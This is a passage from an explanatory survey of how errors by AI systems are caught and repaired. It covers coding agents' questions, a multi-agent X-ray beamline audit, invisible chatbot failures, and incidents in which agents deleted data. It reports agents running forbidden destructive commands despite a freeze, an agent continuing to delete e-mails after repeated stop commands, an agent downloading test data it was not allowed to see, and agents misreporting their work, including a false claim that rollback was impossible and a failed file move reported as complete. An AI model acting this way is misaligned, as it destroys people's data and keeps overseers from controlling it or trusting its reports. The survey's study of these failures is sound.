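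Users don't seem to interrupt more in SWE-chat than in Anthropic's data. In SWE-chat, they interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. The two datasets therefore differ mainly in how often Claude asks questions.

The likeliest explanation is that the two studies count questions differently. SWE-chat seems to count uses of AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that shows the user a set of options. Its logs contain 8,601 uses of this tool across all agents and about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 per 100 prompts, which is close to the reported 3%. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its stops, and these cover much more than unclear requests:

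| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If Claude ended an ordinary reply by asking which of two designs the user preferred, Anthropic would probably count the question and SWE-chat would not.

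The users differ as well. Anthropic drew on 500,000 sessions from all kinds of Claude Code users, while SWE-chat covers 589 users who chose to publish their logs. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Many SWE-chat users give precise technical instructions, which leave the agent less to ask about. Timing is less likely to explain the difference, because the two periods overlap in early 2026 and the SWE-chat rates stayed fairly stable until September. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and outsiders can't check its private logs, but it concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

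Anthropic's comparison also leaves out objections users make after the agent finishes its turn. In SWE-chat, these objections were about ten times as common as interruptions and about fifteen times as common as the agent's questions. Even if SWE-chat missed two thirds of the questions, users would have redirected the agent far more often than it asked them questions.

As users gain experience, they also do more of their checking after the agent has started. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupt more often, so they are still supervising, but they have to notice problems while the agent is working.

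Asking more questions would prevent only some of the agent's mistakes. Tang and colleagues trace 15.36% of their episodes to ambiguous instructions, such as the request for pages. In 36.49%, the agent failed to follow a clear instruction, and in a further 26.85% the cause is unclear from the log.

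## An X-ray experiment run by people and AI agents together

Tang and colleagues mostly counted mistakes that a developer had objected to. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) also covers mistakes that agents caught. One scientist and five AI agents ran three X-ray experiments. The researchers kept every message, including those between agents, and found 392 corrections. The scientist caught 57 of the errors (15%), and the researchers credited the scientist with only one fix. In Tang and colleagues' coding sessions, 91% of the visible repairs followed a developer's objection.

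### Mapping a film of tiny rods

The main sample was a thin film of semiconductor nanorods that had arranged themselves into regular patterns. Such films could serve as sources of polarized light, but only if the rods point the same way over a large enough area. The rods lie flat in layers in the lamellar structure and stand upright in the hexagonal one. Each structure scatters X-rays differently, so sending a beam through the film shows which structure is present and how the rods are oriented.

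To save time, the experiment measures only some of the points. A statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the whole map from the measurements so far, and a scoring rule uses this estimate to pick the next position. The equipment then moves the sample, takes an X-ray image, analyses it and repeats the cycle. The scientist decides what to look for and can change that goal along the way. In the first session, the goal was to find the strongest signal from standing rods, in the second, the edge of a region, and in the third, the areas where the rods share a direction.

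The experiment took place on an X-ray beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Brookhaven Lab's *A VISION for an AI Lab Partner* describes these beamlines as in demand. Luthra and colleagues write that such an experiment typically needs three experts, and that setting up a basic one used to take about six hours. With the agents, one scientist needed about two hours.

The scientist mostly talked to a lead agent, which turned goals into tasks for four specialists:

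- The operator ran the beamline's controls.
- The analyst turned X-ray images into numbers, such as the height of a peak.
- The steering agent set up the program that chose the next position.
- The writer produced live plots and reports.

All five ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote and changed the programs that connected the steps, while established scientific software did the measuring and the statistics.

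### How the ledger assigns each error

After the experiments, an audit program used a newer Claude model to search the transcripts for corrections, meaning messages showing that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each correction, it looked for the message that introduced the error, the message in which someone first caught it, and the message that reported the fix. A link between these messages counted only if the model accepted it in at least two of three separate checks.

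In one case, the scientist gave a value for the X-ray pattern that was off by a factor of ten. The lead agent noticed the error, and the analyst confirmed it.

These are the results for each session, as percentages of all the corrections in it:

| | Session 1 (of 87) | Session 2 (of 162) | Session 3 (of 143) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist introduced the error | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Lead agent introduced it | 61% | 45% | 45% |
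| A specialist introduced it | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| No introducing message found | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Scientist caught it | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Lead agent caught it | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| A specialist caught it | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Scientist reported the fix later | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lead agent reported the fix later | 31% | 15% | 15% |
| A specialist reported the fix later | 10% | 19% | 21% |
| One message both corrected the error and reported the fix | 20% | 19% | 29% |
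| No fix needed | 38% | 41% | 32% |
| Fix needed but not found | 0% | 5% | 3% |

"Error" here includes false statements, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 146 of the 392 cases, a false statement was the only error, and nothing in the code or settings had to change. The ledger credits each fix to whoever reported it, who may not always be the one who made it.

Two OpenAI models checked all 392 corrections. They accepted a correction only if every link was right, including the name attached to each step. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 84% and GPT-6 Astra 79%. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the corrections both models accepted, the share involving two or more participants was 58% to 70% across the sessions, almost the same as the 59% to 68% among all corrections.

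Individual entries are less certain than these totals. A human annotator accepted 18 of 21 sampled corrections, and Sol accepted 19 of the same 21, but their published agreement (16 of 21) implies that they never rejected the same correction. The models and the annotator judged only corrections that the audit program had already found, so their checks don't show how many it missed.

### Who caught whose errors

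Adding up the three sessions shows who caught the errors that each participant made:

| Who made the error | Errors | Caught by the one who made it | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by another specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 10% | – | 67% | 24% |
| Lead agent | 190 | 46% | 14% | – | 39% |
| A specialist | 145 | 27% | 18% | 46% | 10% |

Of the 335 errors by agents, the agent that made the error caught 38%, another agent caught 46%, and the scientist caught 16%. The self-caught errors are not evidence of intrinsic self-correction, because the agents were running programs and receiving data and messages all the time, and any of these could have prompted a second look. The counts also can't include errors that an agent caught in its private reasoning before it sent a message.

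The agents caught nearly all of the scientist's mistakes, which were mostly slips and rough estimates. For example, the scientist named the wrong data folder and once said that no data had been collected when the files were already on disk. The scientist also gave a nominal distance between the sample and the detector, which the analyst showed was inaccurate using a calibration measurement.

In at least 98 (42%) of the 234 cases where someone reported a fix, a different participant had caught the error. When an agent was at fault and someone reported a fix, the agent that had made the error usually fixed it (150 of 196 cases). People in conversation also tend to let speakers correct their own errors, but the reason here is more practical. Each agent was responsible for its own programs, so a fault in the steering code went back to the steering agent no matter who had noticed it.

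In the second session, the specialists caught 59% of the lead agent's errors, compared with 30% and 25% in the other two. The lead agent could hold only a fifth as much text in that session, and its software had to condense the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this is why the specialists had to correct so many of its statements about their programs. The scientist caught a smaller share of the errors in that session than in the others. How much a person has to catch may therefore depend on how much text the lead agent can hold.

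When two agents settled an error between themselves, the ledger doesn't record whether either of them told the scientist.

### The wrong structure and the wrong grid

In one case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had shifted toward the hexagonal structure rather than the lamellar one. The lead agent and the steering agent found and corrected a bias in how the program chose positions.

This error was silent because the equipment can take good images in the wrong part of the film, and nothing in such an image shows that the location is wrong. To notice the drift, someone had to know which structure the experiment was meant to follow and see that the equipment was measuring elsewhere. Until then, the team was using scarce beamtime on the wrong places.

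The other error, in the third session, involved the minimum step, the smallest distance allowed between two measurements. The team had set it to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw in the writer's live plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The steering agent then found that its code was not applying the setting properly and corrected the code.

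The lead agent had checked the setting but not its effect, like coding agents that sometimes declare a feature finished without running it. The error probably did little harm, because the beam was 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide and measurements 0.05 mm apart already overlapped.

A short program could also have caught it by comparing the setting with the positions, all of which the software logged. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of agents that write research papers, relies on such checks. In five runs, they stopped 85 errors, such as citations that pointed nowhere, and the agent that had made each error fixed it. The checks were sometimes wrong. A check for the drift would be harder to write, because it would have to account for what the scientist was looking for, which changed during the experiments.

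Luthra and colleagues conclude from cases like these that agents and people detect errors in complementary ways. Agents find causes in code and logs, while the scientist judges whether the results make physical sense. The two cases fit this well, but the totals are less clear. Software and coordination accounted for 67% of the corrections in the first session but only 47% in the third. If the scientist mainly caught scientific errors, the share of errors the scientist caught should have risen between those sessions, but it went from 20% to 18%.

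### Expertise and a good record

The same scientist took part in all three sessions, so the study can't show how well a less experienced person would have done. A beginner might see the grid in the plot but not recognize that the program was following the wrong structure.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants worked with AI on a data-analysis task, and a silent error in how the data were labelled ended up in a notebook that looked complete. Seven of nine novices and four of six experts missed it, though the groups are too small to compare. The scientist at the beamline had the advantage of watching the plots as the data came in.

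The live plot helped the scientist during the experiments. The audit took place afterward, so its record played no part in catching the drift or the grid. But a full record can help people find errors in finished work. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for flaws in research done by AI systems. It was right 51% of the time when it read only the final paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

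In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took a paper that their research agent had produced, planted 36 errors in it, and gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find problems. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and they found one planted error in total, an average of 0.25 each. The other four also had the agent's full record and an AI assistant that could search it, and they found an average of 3.5 each. The first group was not allowed to use AI tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the record and how much from the assistant.

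A second experiment does separate them, though with AI auditors instead of people. The researchers falsified 25 claims in a list of 50, and the auditors had to identify them. The auditors scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

A good record can also help repair an error. Queen and colleagues' research agent downloaded test data it was not supposed to see. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round of work, and the researchers went back to the checkpoint before it and continued with stricter controls. At a beamline, returning to a checkpoint would restore only the software. The team would still have lost the time it had used, and the X-rays may have changed the sample.

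### Three sessions and the errors nobody caught

The 392 corrections come from three sessions with one scientist, one beamline and one kind of agent software, so the study is smaller than that number suggests. Corrections within a session are also not independent, since one faulty program can cause a series of them. The scientist's share of catches ranged from 9% to 20% across the three sessions, and a fourth could easily fall outside that range. Luthra and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to other teams.

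The bigger gap is that an error enters the ledger only when someone corrects it. If everyone had missed the grid, the ledger would not include it. The finding that agents caught 84% of their errors between them therefore covers only the errors that somebody caught.

Queen and colleagues could count the errors their reviewers missed because the researchers had planted those errors themselves. The two groups of reviewers made 15 finds in total, some of which may have been the same error, so at least 21 of the 36 planted errors got past all eight reviewers. This is not an estimate for the beamline, because the researchers had left out the most obvious errors and the reviewers had only an hour. The X-ray team planted no errors, so the number it missed is unknown.

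## Chat failures that the user never mentions

Researchers can look for errors that nobody caught, which the beamline audit could not find, by having language models read finished conversations and judge the answers. Potts and Sudhof did this in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The models labelled 63% of the conversations as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

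### Eight kinds of invisible failure

To label the conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read all of them and noted signs of quality, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus 4.6 then used these notes to decide whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

| Label | Meaning | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
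| Invisible | Something went wrong, but the user gave no open sign of it | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | The user showed that there was a problem, for example by correcting the answer | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | Both happened in the same conversation | 5,557 | 9% |

"Invisible" describes the user's behaviour, so it doesn't mean the same as "silent". If a user gets obvious gibberish and leaves without mentioning it, the failure counts as invisible even though the user saw the error.

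Potts and Sudhof sort these failures into eight kinds. In the "confidence trap", the model states something false as fact and the user doesn't challenge it. One user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answered Baltimore. When the user asked for numbers, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user then asked which city had the most homicides, and ChatGPT answered Chicago without mentioning that this contradicted its first answer.

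In a "silent mismatch", the model gives a plausible answer to a question that the user didn't ask. In one case that comes close, a teacher wanted 75 words of directions for leading the first meeting of a teachers' study group, and ChatGPT wrote generic advice about welcoming people and breaking the ice. The reply exceeded the word limit and included no question about which grades or subjects the group covered.

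In a "walkaway", the user stops writing before getting what they wanted. Someone might ask for a cake recipe without nuts, get one with ground almonds, and never send another message.

In a "partial recovery", the conversation goes wrong and is only partly put right. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case from WildChat. A user asked how to say "I'm hungry" in Thai, then suggested a different phrase, "hiu khao", and ChatGPT agreed that this was common too. But when the user guessed that a similar phrase meant "thirsty", ChatGPT rejected the guess and offered another word, and the conversation ended there. The guess was nearly right, since the ordinary Thai phrase is "hiu nam".

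The other four kinds are answers that drift from the request, loops in which the model repeats itself despite corrections, contradictions that it doesn't acknowledge, and failures that fit no pattern.

The user who asked about murders may well have noticed the error. Asking for Chicago's number looks like a check, and it led to the right city. So an invisible failure is one the user didn't complain about, though it may still have been noticed or repaired.

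### How many conversations really failed

The 63% failure rate is much less secure than the 79% invisible share. In an earlier version of the paper, a single model labelled 168,563 WildChat conversations and counted only 18% as failures. That version counted a failure only when the answer missed what the user had asked for, and it was designed to exclude doubtful cases. The newer version counts any sign of failure. The invisible share hardly changed between versions, rising from 78% to 79%.

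WildChat also contains many versions of a viral prompt that asks the model to write instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. A follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), sampled about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and found 4,335 that used the prompt. All of them date from before October 2024, and they make up about a quarter of the sample up to then. The models of the time seem to have handled the prompt badly. If the 100,000 conversations contain a similar share, this prompt could account for up to two fifths of all the failures.

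The invisible share has a different weakness, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Nearly every failure in these conversations counts as invisible, whatever the user thought of the answer. In conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share falls to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof's numbers imply that one-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although the two researchers maintain otherwise. The 13,189 visible and mixed failures must nearly all come from longer conversations. If they make up half of the failures there, about 13,000 invisible failures make up the other half. That leaves roughly 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or 73%, in one-message conversations.

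The 50% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often people don't mention a failure when they have the chance. Even this figure may be too high, because a failure in the last answer of a long conversation also has no user message after it.

The models also had trouble interpreting silence. When they judged the conversations directly, they barely agreed on which ones were walkaways (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is unsurprising, because the log is the same whether the cook replaced the almonds with flour or baked the cake as written. Two researchers each checked 100 conversations from the earlier version, but they could see the model's labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had judged independently, so their checks don't resolve the question.

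### New answers to old prompts

The models behind these conversations are now far out of date, so Potts and Sudhof had 2026 models answer 2,000 of the one-message prompts. The share of failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that finding means little because no user was there to read the new answers and object.

The fall in failures is more informative, and it is hard to reconcile with a prediction in the earlier version. In that version, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed about 1,000 failures and judged that 94% would probably persist with a much more capable model. Its main reason was that the failures came from habits rather than a lack of ability. In 79% of the failures, the model had answered when it should have asked what the user meant. Yet the failure rate on the 2,000 prompts fell by more than three quarters.

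Some of that fall may be due to the labelling models. Potts and Sudhof point out that these models can spot errors partly because they are much more capable than the models that made them. They lose that advantage when the answers come from models of their own generation, whose mistakes they may share.

A low failure rate can still mean a lot of failures. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a 1% failure rate would have meant 26 million failures a day.

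### Users who object more

The follow-up study compares users by their skill with AI, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated from each conversation. The table shows the lowest and highest of four skill levels. It excludes the Midjourney conversations and another large group that seems to come from a bot in an online game. The mixed share can be calculated from the other two shares.

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
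|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Share that were mixed | 2% | 19% |

The most skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. Their conversations were also more strongly associated with partial recovery. Potts and Sudhof conclude that people should question and refine what a model gives them, and that products should encourage this.

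That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Refining and questioning answers counted as signs of skill in the rating, and passive acceptance counted as a lack of it. Users who objected were therefore more likely to be rated as skilled, and their objections also made their failures visible.

The table also overstates how much skilled users catch. Entirely invisible failures occurred in about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations and 14% of the most skilled users'. Adding mixed failures, which also include a problem that the user let pass, brings the figures to 21% and 26%, so unmentioned problems were slightly more common in the most skilled users' conversations.

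### What users do about friction

Shao and colleagues studied a much newer set of 249,834 conversations, held on Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool in which a model answers fixed questions about each conversation. The researchers saw only grouped results, not the conversations themselves.

In 49.7% of the conversations, there was some friction, such as a misunderstanding, an incorrect output or a failed attempt to reach the user's goal. The user alone caused it in 19.4% of these cases, nearly always by making too vague a request, and Claude alone caused it in 38.6%. Both contributed in the other 42.0%, typically when Claude misread a vague request.

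In another WildChat conversation in the paper, a user asked for a comic video script in which "NK" answers questions from the Web, and ChatGPT wrote one about North Korea. The user corrected the misreading in one reply, "NK as in Night King", a character in *Game of Thrones*, and ChatGPT wrote a new script about him. If the user had left instead, this would have been an invisible failure.

On Claude.ai, users took active steps in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The last two rows of this table follow from the published totals, assuming that everything in the first three rows counts as active:

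| What the user did | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting Claude or supplying missing material | 49.7% |
| Rephrased the request | 22.3% |
| Started over in the same chat | 0.8% |
| Took another active step, such as asking a clarifying question | about 6% |
| Responded passively, for example by leaving the repair to Claude or changing the subject | 21.3% |

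Shao and colleagues call friction productive if it leads to clarification, better understanding or a better result. Direct repair was productive in 61.8% of cases, and clarifying questions and similar checks in 67.1%. The most successful narrower strategies were challenging Claude's reasoning (81.5%), asking for a simpler output (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rephrasing worked less well, probably because it often gives Claude no new information. Changing the wording was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and trying again after removing an image was unproductive in 40.4%.

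These rates don't show that any user would do better by challenging Claude's reasoning. People who can challenge it probably know the subject, and a request for a simpler output is easy to satisfy. A conversation also counts as "productive" if it made progress, even if the final answer was wrong.

The researchers tested the labels only lightly. For each question, they compared a model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement was 56% at first, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100% on the sampled conversations. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million conversations.

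Active steps also include actions other than repairing Claude's mistakes. A user counts as active if they apply emotional pressure to get past a refusal, or if they paste in the text of a web page that Claude couldn't open. In the web page case, the user had been told about the error and only had to supply the missing text.

### Why both findings can hold

Users let 79% of failures pass in one study and acted on 78.7% of friction in the other. These findings are compatible because the first percentage is out of all the failures that the models could find, while the second is out of conversations in which trouble had usually already become apparent.

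Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, and the conversation reveals the error in only 20 cases, through an error message, for example, or a result that the user can see is wrong. If users act in 16 of those 20 cases and in none of the other 80, a study of only the visible errors will report that users act on 80% of them, while a study of all 100 errors will report that users let 84% pass.

The separation isn't perfect in the real data. The question about friction also covers incorrect outputs, so the model may have flagged some wrong answers that the user never reacted to. Those cases would count as passive and lower the 78.7%.

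The different denominators don't fully explain the gap, though. Users acted on friction in about 39% of all Claude.ai conversations, whereas only 13% of WildChat conversations had a visible or mixed failure. Friction is broader than failure because it includes the user's own vague requests. The Claude.ai conversations were also longer, averaging 6.5 turns even for the least important tasks, so those users had more chances to respond. The simulated users who revealed their requests in pieces almost never objected, and in that respect they are more like many WildChat users than like Claude.ai users.

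### Repaired elsewhere or never repaired

Neither study follows the user after the conversation ends, so a user who said nothing about an error may have fixed it later. Shao and colleagues note that people may edit an answer after they leave, and that the 0.8% who started over does not include anyone who opened a new chat. Laban's team recommends opening a new chat, but in the old chat's log, a user who does so looks the same as one who gave up.

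Developers probably often fix an agent's errors without mentioning them, given how much agent-written code they delete. But people also miss errors, as most participants in the data-analysis experiment did.

Which of the two is more likely probably depends on how easily the user can check the answer. In the earlier version of their study, Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users are often experts and can run the code. To catch a wrong murder statistic, the user has to know the right number already or look it up. This also limits the best repair strategies on Claude.ai. Correcting a factual error often works, but the user has to recognize the error first.

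Users also accepted output as it was less often when the task was more important. On Claude.ai, they made no changes and asked no follow-up questions in 21% of conversations about the least important tasks and 13% of those about the most important ones, such as legal filings. An error in an answer accepted this way would remain unless somebody caught it after the chat.

Researchers would have to compare the model's answer with what the user finally did with it to tell hidden repairs from errors that nobody repaired. A hidden repair takes the user's time, which the chat log doesn't record, whereas an unrepaired error affects whoever relies on the answer, who may never have seen the conversation.

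## Agents that delete data

A company soon notices when an agent has deleted its database, though people may never notice a wrong answer in a chat. Repairing the damage then depends on whether another copy of the data exists and whether the people looking for it know it does.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service turns plain-language descriptions into software. He posted about the project as he went along. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) and other news reports draw mainly on those posts and on the agent's messages, which he shared. Together, the accounts give this order of events:

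1. Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent repeatedly not to change anything without his permission.
2. The agent deleted the app's live database, with records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.
3. Lemkin came back to the project and suspected a deletion. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted running unauthorized commands when he questioned it.
4. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint, was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database.
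5. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin noticed the error and repaired it using a standard feature of the service. The agent disclosed the deletion but gave him false information about the repair.

The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, later wrote that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used one database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized, so the agent had direct access to the live records.

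The agent's claim about the rollback was easy to check, because Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had presented a guess as a fact.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". He also wrote that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. NDTV quotes his promise of a refund and a post-mortem, but Replit doesn't seem to have published a post-mortem. That leaves only the agent's explanation, that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. Models produce such explanations afterwards, when asked, so this one is weak evidence of the cause.

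### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access key it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions.

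An AI agent ran a single command to delete a volume, assuming that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The volume held both the live database and the regular backups, and the command deleted them in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

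Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups themselves. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

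The two sides disagree about the key. Crane writes that every Railway key has full powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower keys existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice clear. Either way, this key could do far more than its purpose required.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. The list contained no information about how to get the data back.

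### What was left to restore

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it. The agent told the developer that the database was gone and took the blame, but backups restored only part of the data.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent instead deleted everything on a drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

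Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how another Google agent, Gemini CLI, lost a user's files. The agent had to move them into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then checked the old folder, found it empty, as it would have been after a successful move, and reported that this stage was complete.

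| Incident | What the agent deleted | What remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Live database | Replit's checkpoints | The user recovered the data |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | A folder of files | No known copy | Lost |
| Antigravity, 2025 | A whole drive | Nothing in the recycle bin | Mostly lost |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Live database and regular backups | An old backup and off-site copies | Railway recovered the data, apparently in full |
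| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Live database | Backups | Partly recovered |

In both full recoveries, the hosting company held a copy that the agent's commands had not destroyed. The command that deleted PocketOS's data also deleted its regular backups. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent lacks permission to delete it.

A provider can't always restore deleted data, either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked on Railway's forum for the same help that PocketOS had received. A command had wiped the tables in the customer's database, which held bookings and financial records. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway could restore PocketOS's data because a whole volume had disappeared. Here the volume was intact, and Railway couldn't reverse a single command inside it. The customer had saved the database's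 files and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log of changes. It's unclear from the thread whether an agent ran the command, but an agent with access to a database could easily run one like it.

### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an error restores the earlier state. Compensating for it means taking a new action that makes up for some of the harm but leaves the error in place. In the shop example, restoring the stranger's old address would undo the agent's mistake, and forwarding the parcel would compensate for it.

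Some actions can't be undone, only compensated for. A person can't unread an e-mail, as Vanlightly points out, but the sender can follow it with a correction. Some databases are similarly designed never to overwrite an entry, so a wrong entry stays on record and a corrected one follows it. In the tests that restarted agents after a mistake, some errors couldn't be fixed for this kind of reason. For example, an agent could cancel a share order but not delete it.

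PocketOS needed both kinds of repair. Rebuilding the bookings by hand was compensation, since it produced new records that roughly matched the lost ones. It also left gaps, with some recent customers missing from the restored database while the payment system kept charging them. Railway's recovery undid the deletion, but it couldn't restore the time people had lost on Saturday, and someone presumably had to merge the recovered data with the bookings made since.

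Compensation often needs the help of people who had no part in the original task. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The gym might have been able to offer the member something else, but only if somebody told it what had happened. The member had no connection with the agent or its user, and so couldn't object to the error or even know its cause.

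### When a false claim causes the loss

A false claim that data is gone can turn a repairable error into a permanent loss, because people who believe the claim have no reason to keep looking for the data. SaaStr writes that the agent's claim "nearly prevented data recovery", and Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

Delay adds to the danger, because providers often keep deleted data only for a limited time. Suppose a service holds deleted databases for 48 hours, and an agent wrongly tells a user that nothing can be done. If the user believes it and lets two days pass, the data can no longer be recovered.

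Agents are a poor source of advice after an error, because whatever misled them before may still mislead them. When a user asked Gemini CLI to undo its work, it kept looking for the files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to rely on people and systems outside the agent.

People can give bad advice about recovery too. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident and with the same Railway command. A Railway employee cited the documentation and replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, without mentioning Railway's off-site disaster backups. If those backups included the volume, the data may have been recoverable. The thread later closed automatically as "solved", but the customer had also asked for help elsewhere, so the case may have ended better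 than the thread suggests.

### What 695 incidents can and can't show

Wang and colleagues collected failures like these on a larger scale. They searched 3,754 entries in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 entries, or 950 without duplicates. They checked these against the linked news reports and kept 695 in which a system in actual use had failed in its dealings with people.

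Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include ordinary chatbots and Amazon's Alexa. In 453 of the incidents, a person took part at every step, and only the other 242 involved systems that worked more independently. The team sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can belong to several. Four kinds concern what happens after an error:

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of these, with a more independent system |
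|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people | 152 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and this failed | 42 | 17 |
| Those affected couldn't undo the error, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 20 |

The PocketOS deletion is an example of the second kind, since nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. The paper uses Replit to illustrate a different problem, insufficient control, because the agent ignored the limit its user had set in advance.

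An agent called OpenClaw began deleting e-mails from the inbox of a director at Meta who works on AI alignment. She noticed and sent it repeated commands to stop from her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails. Noticing the error early was of limited use because she couldn't force the agent to stop from her phone.

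The 6% in the last row comes from collections of incidents that became public, so it is not the share of all agents' failures that are beyond repair. A deletion that somebody reverses in five minutes rarely makes the news. Failure rates can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Wang and colleagues make no claims about how common each kind of failure is, and they warn that the record may overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and English-language reports.

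Their search also missed relevant entries within the two collections. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 entries it passed over, 23 met the criteria. At that rate, it missed about 230, so the 695 are roughly three quarters of the eligible entries.

A label can also depend on the report's date. Wang and colleagues cite the deletion of PocketOS's backups as an example of an action that removes what an undo would need, although Railway had recovered the data. An incident report can only show that nobody had fixed an error at the time of writing, not that a fix was impossible. Neither collection routinely records whether the outcome was reversible.

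### What the companies changed
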